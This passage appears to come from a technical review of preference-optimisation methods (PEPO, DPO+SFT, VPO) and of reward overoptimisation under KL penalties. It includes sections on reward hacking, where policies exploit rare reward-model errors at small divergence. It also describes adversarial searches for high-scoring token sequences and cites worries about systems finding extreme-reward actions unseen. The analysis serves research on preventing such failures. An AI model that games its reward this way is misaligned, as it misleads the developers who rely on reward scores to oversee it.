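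Pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimisation (PEPO) measures uncertainty by disagreement between models. It splits the preference pairs into L separate subsets and trains a policy on each with a slightly modified DPO loss. After a correction that puts the policies' implicit rewards on a common scale, the final policy gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest probability that any of these policies assigns to it.

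Suppose, ignoring that correction, one member gives three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The minima are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, which rescale to 0.71, 0.14 and 0.14. The response the members agree on gains probability, and the two they disagree on lose it.

The modified loss adds a second kind of caution. In the theoretical version, if a response won w of N comparisons with another, the member estimates the response's chance of winning as w/(N + 2). One win out of one gives 0.33, and ten out of ten gives 0.83. With enough members, the lowest estimate is very likely to be below the true chance.

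For finite sets of prompts and responses, Barla and colleagues prove a single-policy guarantee without assuming anything about the data's source. Coverage here means coverage by the distribution that produced the data, and the guarantee doesn't require knowing its value in advance. However, the bound on the shortfall grows in proportion to the number of possible responses, which is enormous for a language model. χPO's theorem covers more general classes of policy but requires the data's source to be known. Barla and colleagues say the main open problem is to find a DPO-like method with both advantages.

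The guarantee also requires at least 3.5 · log(|X| · |A|²/δ) ensemble members, where |X| and |A| are the numbers of prompts and responses and δ is the allowed probability of failure. For one prompt, 20 responses and a 5% chance of failure, that is 32 members. In a simulation with 20 responses, PEPO worked best with three members, far fewer than the guarantee requires. Adding more slowed learning because each member saw less data.

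In their language-model experiments, Barla and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback and measured how often a Llama-3-70B judge preferred the trained model's answers to the initial model's. With DPO, this win rate rose for a few passes over the data and then fell sharply. With PEPO, it rose and levelled off when the ensemble had three members for the Llama model and two for the 7B models. Stopping DPO at its lowest validation loss did not solve the problem, because checkpoints with a higher loss had higher win rates.

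| Win rate at the best checkpoint (%) | PEPO | χPO | DPO+SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.1 ± 1.5 | 70.7 ± 1.6 | 69.7 ± 1.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2 ± 1.2 | 82.8 ± 1.3 | 72.4 ± 1.6 |

PEPO leads by about 4 to 15 points, but each model was trained with a single random seed, so the standard errors reflect only variation between prompts. The DPO+SFT baseline was trained to imitate rejected answers as well as preferred ones, to approximate the data distribution, and this may have lowered its score.

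These runs also simplify the method. They replace the count-based caution with a constant and take the minimum over members for each token instead of each response. Sampling from the exact policy means drawing a response from one member and accepting it with a probability that depends on how far the others agree. As training continued, so few responses were accepted that evaluating an 8B model took about 80 hours on one GPU, compared with 1.25 hours for the token-level version.

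The ensemble's members share one frozen base model and differ only in small sets of added weights, so they need little extra memory. But generating text still requires running every member. The ensemble is also a rule for combining several models rather than a single set of weights, so developers cannot readily use it as the starting point for further training.

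## The argument that a supervised loss is an adversarial regulariser

χPO obtains pessimism by changing the divergence, and PEPO obtains it by combining several models. Liu and colleagues argue that developers already have a simpler way. Their paper's subtitle is "Your SFT Loss is Implicitly an Adversarial Regularizer", and the claim behind it is that DPO+SFT solves a game in which an adversary picks the reward that judges the policy. The adversary is a minimisation inside the training objective, not a second model, and it drops out of the final loss.

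### The derivation

Let L(r) be the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the N preference pairs. A low L(r) means that the reward r fits the data well. Let E_π[r] and E_base[r] be the average rewards of responses from the policy and the baseline policy, respectively.

1. Choose the policy that does best against an unfavourable reward. For each policy π, the adversary searches a class of candidate rewards for the r that minimises

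   L(r) + η · (E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)).

Training then picks the policy that maximises this minimum. The coefficient η sets how much fit the adversary gives up to reduce the policy's advantage over the baseline.

2. Swap the order. Instead of maximising over policies the minimum over rewards (max-min), minimise over rewards the maximum over policies (min-max).

3. Solve for the policy. With r fixed, only E_π[r] − β · KL(π‖π_ref) depends on π. Its maximum is at the familiar π_r = π_ref · exp(r/β) / Z_r, where it equals the average of β · log Z_r(x) over prompts. What remains is to minimise over r

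   L(r) + η · E_base[β · log Z_r(x) − r(x, y)].

4. Write the reward through that policy, as r = β · log(π_r/π_ref) + β · log Z_r. The bracket becomes −β · log π_r(y|x) + β · log π_ref(y|x), and the last term does not depend on r. In L(r), log Z_r cancels within each pair and leaves the DPO loss. The objective is now

   DPO loss + ηβ · E_base[−log π(y|x)].

The second term is an SFT loss on the baseline's responses, and the sum is the RPO loss. Subtracting the baseline's reward in step 1 is essential because otherwise the adversary could lower every reward by the same amount without worsening the fit, and the intractable log Z_r would remain after step 4.

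### What the adversary does

In the earlier example, responses a, b and c have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 and reference probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and the only comparison is one that a won against b. Suppose the candidate rewards include every assignment of values between 0 and 1, and η is small. The fit then fixes a's reward at 1 and b's at 0, and the adversary can give c whichever value is worst for the policy.

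| Policy: a, b, c | Average true reward | Worst-case advantage over always giving a | Worst-case advantage over the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 (reference) | 0.68 | −0.55 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 0.90, 0, 0.10 | 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.45 |
| 0.50, 0, 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | −1.00 | −0.45 |

If the baseline always gives a, the adversary sets the reward of c to 0, and any probability on c counts against the policy. If the baseline is the reference, which gives c a probability of 10%, the adversary sets the reward of c to 0 when the policy gives c more than 10%, and to 1 when the policy gives it less, because the policy is then less likely than the baseline to produce a valuable response. The safest policy therefore keeps c at 10%, which is why imitating the reference keeps unseen responses at exactly their original probability.

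Ordinary maximum likelihood has no such safeguard, because every reward for c fits the single comparison equally well. If the fitted model happened to give c a reward of 1, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 would produce c 18% of the time.

### Why the swap needs the KL term

The max-min value is at most the min-max value, because choosing a policy before the adversary moves can never give a better result than choosing it afterwards. Liu and colleagues use Ky Fan's 1953 minimax theorem to show that the two values are equal under conditions on the reward class.

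Training has to find the max-min policy, and equal values do not guarantee that solving the min-max problem will find it. In the example with the reference as the baseline and no KL term, the min-max adversary chooses rewards of 1, 0 and 1 for a, b and c. Any mixture of a and c is then a best response, including always giving c, which has the worst guaranteed advantage in the table. With the KL term, each choice of rewards has exactly one best policy, so the policy from the min-max problem must be the max-min policy. At β = 0.1, the adversary gives c a reward of 0.93, and the only best response gives a, b and c probabilities of about 0.90, 0 and 0.10.

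Step 4 also depends on the KL term. Without it, the best policy would reveal only which response scores highest, so nobody could recover the reward from the policy.

### The theorem

Liu and colleagues compare the max-min policy with any competing policy π that the data cover. They set

β = 1/√N and η = √(24T/N) / (1 + e^R)²

and prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the competitor's average true reward exceeds the trained policy's by at most

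[0.61 · (1 + e^R)² · (C² + 1) · √T + KL(π‖π_ref)] / √N.

All rewards lie between 0 and R. The factor (1 + e^R)², which arises for the same reason as the e^(2R) in χPO's bound, is 13.8 at R = 1 and about 22,300 at R = 5.

T measures the complexity of the reward class. It is log(𝒩/δ), where 𝒩 is the number of reward functions needed to approximate every candidate to within 1/(6(1 + e^R)N).

C is a coverage coefficient, but not the average density ratio of the previous section. A candidate reward may underestimate the competitor's advantage over the baseline. C is the largest value, over all candidate rewards, of this shortfall divided by the reward's root-mean-square error on pairs from the dataset. If the competitor is the baseline, its advantage is zero under every reward, so C is zero. The bound is therefore tightest for the baseline, which is the policy that the SFT loss imitates.

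The bound includes the competitor's KL divergence from the reference because the objective penalises every policy by β per nat of divergence. At N = 60,000, this term adds 0.04 to the bound for a competitor 10 nats from the reference and 1.2 for one 300 nats away.

The proof rests on two observations. By construction, the competitor's worst-case score is no higher than the trained policy's. The trained policy's worst-case score in turn cannot exceed its score under the true reward, because the adversary could have chosen the true reward. The shortfall is then at most the amount by which the adversary can underrate the competitor, plus the charge for its divergence. If η is large, the adversary can choose rewards that contradict the data, and it underrates good policies. If η is small, random noise in the fit dominates. The prescribed η balances the two, and both then shrink like 1/√N. (The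 paper's appendix prints η without the factor (1 + e^R)², but the stated bound follows only with it.)

### The weight that the theorem prescribes

The SFT loss has weight ηβ, which works out as

ηβ = √(24T) / [(1 + e^R)² · N].

For a fixed reward class, the weight should therefore be a tenth as large when there is ten times as much data. In the table, N = 60,000, about the size of UltraFeedback, and R = 1, so β = 0.0041. The table also assumes that, for a class with p adjustable parameters, T is roughly p times the logarithm of the required precision, or about 14p here.

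| Reward class | T | η | SFT weight ηβ | Bound on the shortfall at C = 1, without the KL term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 parameters | 100 | 0.014 | 0.00006 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 parameters | 14,000 | 0.17 | 0.0007 | 8.2 |
| 7 billion parameters | 10¹¹ | 460 | 1.9 | 22,000 |

Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, a bound above 1 is uninformative. Even with seven parameters, reducing the bound from 0.69 to 0.1 would take almost 3 million pairs.

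With Liu and colleagues' η of 0.005 and the likely values of β, the SFT weight in their experiments was 0.00005 for the beta series and 0.00025 for the gemma series. The beta series weight is very close to the value in the first row, but this is a coincidence, because that row assumes a reward class with seven parameters and the language model has seven billion. Yuan and colleagues' best weight, about 0.0001 on the total for a 300-token response, is also close to the first row's value. Cho and colleagues' weight of 1 on the total is about 17,000 times the value in the first row and about half the value in the last. Because T is so uncertain, developers cannot use the formula to choose a weight.

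The prescribed β is also unusually small. In Huang and colleagues' summarisation experiment, DPO did very badly at a similar value, 0.005. Those runs had no SFT loss, so they do not contradict the theorem, but they show how much the SFT loss would have to improve the results at such a β.

### Premises about the reward

The proof assumes that the true reward belongs to the candidate class. Otherwise the adversary cannot choose it, and the trained policy's worst-case score may exceed its real one. No reward model reproduces human judgement exactly, though a flexible network may come close. The proof can accommodate small errors, but they weaken its guarantee. If the best candidate is wrong by up to 0.1 on each response, following the same steps with η = 0.014 increases the bound by at most about 0.5. The error contributes 0.2 directly, and the rest comes from its effect on the fit, which the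 proof divides by η. Because η shrinks as data accumulate, this second part grows with N unless the reward class improves too.

In the theorem, "true reward" means the quantity that generates the labels under the Bradley-Terry model. If labellers approve of confident wrong answers, the guarantee applies to their approval, not to correctness.

Assuming bounded rewards seems harmless for a separate reward model, because developers can clip its scores. RPO has no separate reward model, and with one labelled pair per prompt, its loss, like DPO's, reaches its minimum only when the implicit reward gap is infinite. Even enforcing the bound would not restrict the policy much, because at β = 0.0041, rewards between 0 and 1 allow the log density ratios of two responses to differ by 245 nats.

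Part of the bound's dependence on R comes from a loose step in the proof. Liu and colleagues bound the slope of σ from below by 1/(1 + e^R)², but the smallest slope between −R and R is e^R times as large. Using the exact value would reduce the factor in the bound from 13.8 to 5.1 at R = 1 and from 22,300 to 150 at R = 5.

### Coverage of the target and the baseline

The data must also cover comparisons between the competitor and the baseline. It does so if the dataset contains every relevant pair of responses often enough, but C can be finite even when some pairs are missing. Suppose the competitor always gives one good answer and the baseline always gives another. The dataset never compares the two, but half its pairs compare the competitor's answer with a poor answer, and the other half compare the baseline's answer with the same poor answer. The density ratio for the missing pair is infinite,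 but C is at most 2, because errors in the two observed comparisons limit the error in the unobserved one.

The best possible policy may lie far outside the data, in which case the theorem gives no guarantee about it. Every offline algorithm has this limitation. The more practical concern is that developers may not be able to tell which policies the data cover, because C depends on the unknown true reward and they cannot compute it.

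Prompt coverage also matters, because Liu and colleagues extend the result to new prompts by multiplying the bound by the largest ratio of any prompt's frequency in use to its frequency in training. To argue that this ratio is moderate for MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, they converted prompts into vectors of 1,536 numbers and plotted them along the two main directions of variation in the training set. The benchmark prompts overlapped with the training prompts in these plots, but this is weak evidence because the two sets could still differ in the other 1,534 dimensions.

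### The failure without convexity

The swap in step 2 also requires the reward class to be "convex-like". This means that for any two candidate rewards and any weighted average of their objective values, some third candidate must do at least as well for the adversary as that average, against every policy. A class that contains every weighted average of its members meets this condition, such as the class of rewards that are linear in a fixed set of features. The reward functions that a neural network can represent generally do not contain all their weighted averages, because averaging the outputs of two networks usually gives a function that no single network of the same size computes.

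Huang and colleagues prove in Proposition A.1 that this gap matters for any number n ≥ 2 of preference pairs. They use the two-prompt version of the previous section's example with ordinary, good, bad and poor responses. The reward class again has two members, which disagree about which of the two rare responses is the good one, and the competitor always gives the ordinary response.

With probability at least 6%, the dataset contains neither rare response, and both rewards then fit it equally well. Their optimal policies also have the same average SFT loss on samples from the reference, because one policy favours the good response exactly as much as the other favours the bad one, and the reference gives the two responses equal probability. The rewards therefore tie for every SFT weight, including zero, and Huang and colleagues let the learner choose the wrong one. DPO+SFT then falls short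 of the competitor by at least 1/16 if β is at most 1/(2 log n), and by at least log 2/(16 log n) if β is larger.

The max-min objective avoids this failure. If a policy favours either rare response, the adversary can choose the reward under which that response is bad, so the policy with the best worst case favours neither. The table shows the prompt on which the two rewards differ, for n = 100 and β = 0.109.

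| Method | Ordinary | Good | Bad | Poor | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO+SFT after the wrong choice | 0.498 | 0.000 | 0.498 | 0.005 | 0.249 |
| Max-min objective | 0.971 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.495 |

The max-min policy is optimal for the average of the two rewards, which gives the ordinary, good and bad responses a score of 0.5 each. Adding just that average to the class would fix the failure on this dataset, because the min-max version would then select it and DPO+SFT would reach the same policy.

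Imitating the preferred responses instead of the reference's samples would not help, because neither rare response is among the preferred ones and every other response has the same probability under both candidate policies. Breaking ties at random, rather than unfavourably, would only halve the probability of failure.

The proposition does not imply that a large language model trained with DPO+SFT will fail in this way. A class with two members is far from convex, whereas a large network may be able to represent something close to the average of any two rewards that matter. But nothing in the proof shows that it can. For general classes, only the guarantee for the max-min objective remains, because it does not need convexity. Huang and colleagues note that this objective is hard to implement for language models.

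### Whether developers must know the baseline distribution

Barla and colleagues objected in 2026 that the guarantee assumes access to a baseline policy that the data cover well, and that developers who train on other models' responses often lack one.

The complaint is weaker against DPO+SFT than against χPO. The SFT loss needs only samples from the baseline, not its probabilities, so the preferred responses in any preference dataset can serve as those samples. The data cover this baseline almost automatically, because if both responses in a pair are drawn independently from the same source, the preferred response is at most twice as likely as a single draw to be any given response. In Barla and colleagues' three-response example, the mismatch between data and reference that caused χPO to go wrong appears in the bound for the max-min policy as a KL divergence of 8.3 nats, which adds only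 0.03 to the bound at N = 60,000.

The theorem's bound does not account for the error from estimating the SFT loss on a sample. The theorem uses the exact average of the loss over the baseline's responses, whereas a typical dataset has one preferred response per prompt. The average over the dataset is an unbiased estimate for a fixed policy, but it is misleadingly low for a policy that has memorised those responses.

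### Parallel derivations

Two other groups reached similar losses within days of Liu and colleagues. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) starts where step 3 ends. Its method fits a reward to the preferences while penalising the highest KL-regularised value any policy could achieve under that reward. A reward that gives some policy a very high value must therefore fit the preferences well to be chosen.

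Comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant, so the paper requires the average reward to be zero under a fixed "calibration policy". This serves the same purpose as subtracting the baseline's reward. The penalty then becomes an SFT loss on the calibration policy's responses, which the paper interprets as a forward KL divergence pulling the trained policy towards the calibration policy. Its formula sums the DPO loss over pairs, whereas Liu and colleagues average it, so the same coefficient gives the SFT loss a different weight relative to the DPO loss in each formula.

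Cen and colleagues start from the min-max form, so they can obtain the loss without swapping the minimum and maximum. However, their guarantees assume rewards that are linear in known features, and Huang and colleagues point out that this assumption provides the convexity the argument requires.

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) keeps an explicit reward model. It uses a squared error to train the policy so that the difference between the policy's implicit rewards for two responses matches the difference between the reward model's scores. If the scores differ by 1.2 and β is 0.1, the log density ratios should differ by 12. Because this target is finite, training does not drive the margin to infinity, as DPO can. Developers can compute all the scores before training begins and can also use unlabelled pairs of responses.

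Fisch and colleagues add pessimism by replacing the single reward model with a family of plausible ones and maximising the policy's worst-case improvement over that family. They show that this amounts to adding a KL term to the squared-error loss. The adversary can choose only from this family, whereas in Liu and colleagues' version it can choose any candidate reward but is penalised for a poor fit. In Fisch and colleagues' experiments, the method performed about as well as DPO and IPO when the preference data were unbiased, and significantly better when the data were biased.

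### Reversing the sign

When the dataset is fixed, Cen and colleagues' method penalises reward functions that imply a high value. When developers can collect new comparisons during training, a sign in the formula flips and the method favours those reward functions. The SFT term also changes sign, so it pushes the policy away from the calibration policy's responses. This makes the method optimistic, which is a standard way to encourage exploration in reinforcement learning.

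In the example with a, b and c, an optimistic learner would give the unseen response c a reward of 1. At β = 0.1 the policy would then produce c 18% of the time, and about 30% of new pairs drawn from the policy would compare a with c. Labellers would prefer a in 73% of those pairs, so the estimated reward of c would soon fall. If c were an excellent response, the same comparisons would show that too. Optimism would be dangerous with a fixed dataset, because there would be no new labels to correct the mistake.

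*Exploratory Preference Optimization*, by Xie and colleagues, also from 2024, uses this reversed sign. Huang and colleagues report that it has strong guarantees for general policy classes without any convexity condition, and they find the contrast with DPO+SFT surprising. The contrast arises partly because an optimistic learner maximises over both the reward and the policy, and the order of two maximisations never matters. The pessimistic version instead minimises over the reward and maximises over the policy, so swapping the order requires a special property of the reward class.

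### From the ideal objective to a trained network

Both the bound and the swap apply to exact solutions over all policies that produce only responses the reference can produce. Actual training adjusts one network's weights in small steps, and Liu and colleagues made one pass over the data for the beta series and two for the gemma series. The proof does not cover a policy that stops before reaching the optimum.

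Longer training would not necessarily bring practice closer to the theory, because it pushes the policy towards memorising the preferred responses, as in Cho and colleagues' run of 100 passes. The theorem's guarantee does not apply to such a policy, because its implicit reward is unbounded and it has fitted particular samples instead of the baseline distribution.

The SFT loss constantly pushes the model towards the preferred response, whether or not any of these premises holds. That push was enough to prevent a fall in the refusal rate of Razin and colleagues' chat models, and it can be explained without an adversary.

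Liu and colleagues say that RPO's modest lead over DPO on benchmarks matches their theory. But an upper bound on RPO's shortfall does not imply that DPO will do worse on a given dataset. A more direct test would be whether the best η depends on the dataset size N as the theorem says. UltraFeedback has about 60,000 prompts and the gemma series' dataset about 7,000, so for the same reward class the theorem's η would be roughly three times as large for the gemma series. But Liu and colleagues tuned η on held-out data and chose 0.005 for both.

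## Large failures at small divergence

A limit on the KL divergence is a reliable safeguard only if every policy within the limit is acceptable. A policy can stay very close to the reference and still fail if the reward model makes rare but enormous errors, if many small changes in behaviour add up, or if the reference gives some probability to bad behaviour.

### Heavy-tailed and light-tailed error

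Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. How well a KL penalty controls the error depends on how quickly its extreme values become rare among the reference's responses. A quantity X is heavy-tailed if, for every a > 0,

e^(at) · P(X > t) → ∞ as t → ∞,

so that extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential. Otherwise it is light-tailed, as normal and exponential distributions are. With the heavy tail P(X > t) = 1/t², one response in 100 exceeds 10 and one in 10,000 exceeds 100. With the light tail e^(−t), one in 22,000 exceeds 10, and about one in 10⁴³ exceeds 100.

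Suppose the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference and has a finite average. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any M, however large, and any ε > 0, however small, some policy π satisfies

E_π[U] > M and KL(π‖π_ref) < ε.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the true reward is light-tailed, its average approaches the reference policy's average as the KL divergence goes to zero. So when heavy-tailed error makes the proxy reward heavy-tailed, some policies can earn arbitrarily high average proxy reward as their divergence approaches zero, while their average true reward approaches the reference's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it.

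The proof constructs such a policy by making very high scores slightly more common and leaving everything else in proportion. Suppose the reference's scores start at 1 and exceed t with probability 1/t², which gives an average of 2. The new policy raises the probability of exceeding t to 10/t. Responses above t have an average score of 2t, so they now contribute 10/t · 2t = 20 to the average. The density ratio of these responses is 10t, and the KL divergence is about

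(10/t) · (log(10t) − 1).

The last column of the table shows what the same change in probability would cost if the reference exceeded t with probability e^(−t).

| t | Reference's chance of exceeding t | Policy's chance | Average proxy reward | KL (nats) | KL with an exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 21.8 | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 22.0 | 0.082 | 9.9 |
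| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.00001 | 22.0 | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the KL divergence approaches zero as t grows, because the logarithm of the density ratio rises much more slowly than the frequency of the extreme responses falls. Larger gains require almost as little divergence. At t = 1,000,000, a policy that exceeds t with probability 1,000/t has an average score of about 2,000 and a KL divergence of 0.02 nats. With the exponential tail, a gain of about 10 points requires about 10 nats, however large t is.

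### Light-tailed, independent error

The outlook is much better if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward has no upper limit, then

E[V] → ∞ as β → 0

under the optimal policy. Weakening the penalty therefore raises true reward without limit.

The formula for π* shows why. It multiplies each response's probability by exp(U/β), which equals exp(V/β) · exp(X/β). If V and X are independent under the reference, the second factor changes the distribution of the error but not that of the true reward. The average true reward is then the same as a perfect reward model would give at the same β, and the error only wastes divergence. If V and X are both standard normal and β = 0.5, the optimal policy raises each by 2 points and moves 4 nats from the reference. A perfect reward model would give the same true gain for 2 nats. (Strictly,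 the tails must be lighter than any exponential. With an exponential tail, Z(x) becomes infinite once β is small enough, and no optimal policy exists.)

The difference between heavy and light tails also matters for methods that don't use KL. Kwa and colleagues also consider a policy that keeps only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises, the average true reward falls back to the reference policy's average if the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail. If the error's tail is light enough, the average true reward grows without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the error. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation does not help the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

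### Tests on real reward models

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with both models, and 16,000 shorter texts written by Llama 7B-chat with Starling alone. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores on Llama's texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous because of an outlier. The results on Llama's texts are the better guide, since nobody would use a source of random tokens as the reference policy.

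Random sampling says little about events rarer than one in 16,000, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for high-scoring sequences with an algorithm designed for attacking language models. The best one scored 2.2377, compared with an average of −0.3329 for Llama's own texts, and its log-probability under Llama was −1339.70. A policy that produced this sequence a fraction α = 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a divergence of about

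α · (log α + 1339.70) = 13.35 nats

and would gain

α · (2.2377 + 0.3329) = 0.026

in average reward. (The paper prints minus signs in both brackets, but its results follow only with plus signs.) For the same 13.35 nats, a policy could produce only responses from the top 1.6 in a million, which would average almost five standard deviations above the mean if scores are normally distributed.

The sequence was therefore far from dangerous. A policy could use it only about once in 13,000 responses while keeping its contribution to the divergence below 0.1 nats, so it would have to score about 13,000 to raise the average by one point. But the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, and light-tailed scores are only indirect evidence of light-tailed errors. V and X could both be heavy-tailed and cancel out when added, though Kwa and colleagues think this unlikely.

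A reward model with a limited input length can give only finitely many scores, so its scores are bounded and cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. In practice, the size of the bound matters. If all scores lie between 0 and R, a policy at a divergence of K nats can gain at most R · √(K/2), which is 2 points for R = 10 and K = 0.08. Clipping the reward therefore rules out large proxy gains at tiny divergences, but it can introduce an error if the true reward is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one.

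### Why light tails are not enough

If open reward models have light-tailed errors, the theorem about independent error predicts that true reward should keep rising, but it fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues think this is most likely because error and true reward are not independent. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models might have heavier-tailed errors than the open ones.

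They give an example in which the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward, but its size varies. The true reward is standard normal. The error is normal with a variance of 4 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Almost all responses with a very high proxy reward then come from the middle group, because only that group contains large errors. As the threshold rises, the average true reward approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but within the middle group the responses with the highest true reward are the most likely to pass the threshold.)

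Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, examine two kinds of dependence, again by selecting responses above a threshold m. In the first, the true reward and the error are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c. The average true reward of the selected responses then grows like

m · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the slope is 0.67 for c = 0 and 0.63 for c = 0.2. The slope is positive whenever the proxy and the true reward are initially positively correlated. Therefore, when all the variables are normally distributed, correlation between the proxy's error and the true reward does not by itself produce overoptimisation.

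The second case combines a heavy-tailed error with a true reward that is exponentially distributed with mean 1, and large errors occur mainly on responses with low true reward. If the chance of an error above t is 1/t², the average true reward of the selected responses falls roughly as 1/m², to about 0.01 at m = 10. This is worse than catastrophic Goodhart, because true reward falls towards its minimum instead of returning to the reference's average. A lighter power-law tail makes true reward fall faster here, since a large error then implies an even lower true reward. How the error depends on true reward can therefore matter as much as how heavy its tail is.

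### Whether training would find such policies

The heavy-tail theorem proves that bad policies exist near the reference, but it doesn't prove that training reaches them. Kwa and colleagues expect that training with an ordinary penalty would more likely increase both proxy reward and divergence, and that true reward might increase too.

For this failure to occur, training also has to sample the extreme responses. In the example, a million responses from the reference would contain about one with a score above 1,000 and almost certainly none above 1,000,000. A commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post presenting the same results, argued that any response extreme enough to change the policy would stand out in the training logs. The post's author had written that it was impossible to distinguish such a policy from the reference by watching its behaviour, and changed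 this to "difficult". The author was more worried about future systems that might work out which actions earn extreme rewards without first trying them in training.

A fixed limit on divergence creates a further problem, because divergence used for one change in the policy's behaviour leaves less for others. Kwa and colleagues describe a toy model with three adjustable quantities: the quality of ordinary responses, the frequency of reward hacking (exploiting errors to get a high score) and its severity (the size of the error exploited).

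Suppose the error has the 1/t² tail, and the policy exploits errors above t = 1,000 in 1% of its responses. This adds 20 to the average proxy reward. The policy has also raised the quality of its responses by 0.5 standard deviations, which adds 0.125 nats of KL divergence if quality is normally distributed. Raising the error threshold to 10,000 would multiply the reward from exploited errors by ten but add another 0.046 nats. The policy would then have to reduce its divergence elsewhere by the same amount.

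| How the policy pays for greater severity | Frequency of hacking | Gain in quality | Proxy reward from hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 1% | 0.50 | 20 |
| Hack less often | 0.66% | 0.50 | 133 |
| Give up some quality | 1% | 0.40 | 200 |

The policy gains 67 more points of proxy reward by giving up 0.1 points of quality than by hacking less often. The total divergence is the same in all three rows, so monitoring it would not distinguish them. The example assumes that training can find errors of any size, which the commenter doubted.

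### Penalties on large density ratios

The forum post suggests capping the density ratio itself. If no response's probability may rise more than 100-fold, the best policy in the 1/t² example produces only the top 1% of responses and has an average score of 20, whatever its divergence. Best-of-n sampling already has such a cap, because its density ratio cannot exceed n.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use the Rényi divergence instead. For an order α > 1 it is

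D_α = log(E_ref[ρ^α]) / (α − 1),

where ρ is the density ratio. It approaches KL as α approaches 1, and at α = 2 it is the logarithm of the coverage coefficient. In the table with thresholds from 100 to 1,000,000, the KL divergence falls almost to zero, but D₂ stays at about 4.6.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on D_α also limits the gain in proxy reward for tails of the form exp(−t^θ), including heavy tails, where θ is below 1. The theorem does not cover power laws such as 1/t², and it guarantees nothing about true reward.

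They tested the penalty by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO. Because open reward models usually look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, they made the tail heavier by raising the size of each proxy score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and keeping its sign. A stronger reward model served as the true reward. With a KL penalty, true reward rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference, whereas with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10 it generally rose and levelled off.

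This matches the predicted pattern, but the tail may not be the only cause. Raising the score to the eighth power turns 2 into 256, while β stayed at 1, so the KL penalty also became much weaker relative to the reward. The higher-order Rényi penalty had a further advantage because it is never smaller than the KL penalty for the same policy and β.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues left the scores unaltered and trained a policy to attack an eight-billion-parameter reward model by feeding it token sequences directly, including meaningless ones. Under a KL penalty, the distribution of scores developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and a separate reward model's scores rose and then fell. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4, both models' scores tended to rise and level off. Optimisation can therefore produce more extreme scores than ordinary sampling suggests,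 though a tail can be heavier than normal without being heavy in the sense of the theorem. The attack also left out the prompt, unlike ordinary RLHF.

### Similar actions, different situations

An agent that acts over many steps can fail even when no reward is extreme. Suppose it acts for 1,000 steps and at each one may take a wrong turn from which it never returns. The reference policy takes that turn with probability 0.0001 per step, and the trained policy with probability 0.005. The KL divergence between their action probabilities, averaged over all steps, is 0.003 nats. Yet the trained policy spends about 80% of its steps after the wrong turn, compared with about 5% for the reference.

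*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore proposes penalising the difference between the two policies' occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends taking each action in each situation, usually with less weight on later steps. In the example, the KL divergence between the two policies' shares of time on either side of the turn is 1.9 nats.

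Their theorem assumes that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation k over the situations and actions that the reference produces. Measuring both gains in standard deviations under the reference, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/k) · [proxy gain − √((1 − k²)(C − 1))],

where C is the coverage coefficient of the policy's occupancy measure. If k = 0.8, C = 1.5 and the proxy gain is 0.6, true reward must rise by at least 0.22. If k = 0.5, the bound is slightly negative and guarantees no improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can provide a general guarantee of this kind.

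Tests of the idea covered four simulated environments and RLHF. In one environment, a policy gives insulin to diabetic patients, and the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step looks similar to the reference policy but lets glucose drift far outside the healthy range. The table shows the median true reward over five random seeds. Higher is better, and the figures for traffic and glucose are in thousands.

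| Environment | Reference | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on occupancy | χ² on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
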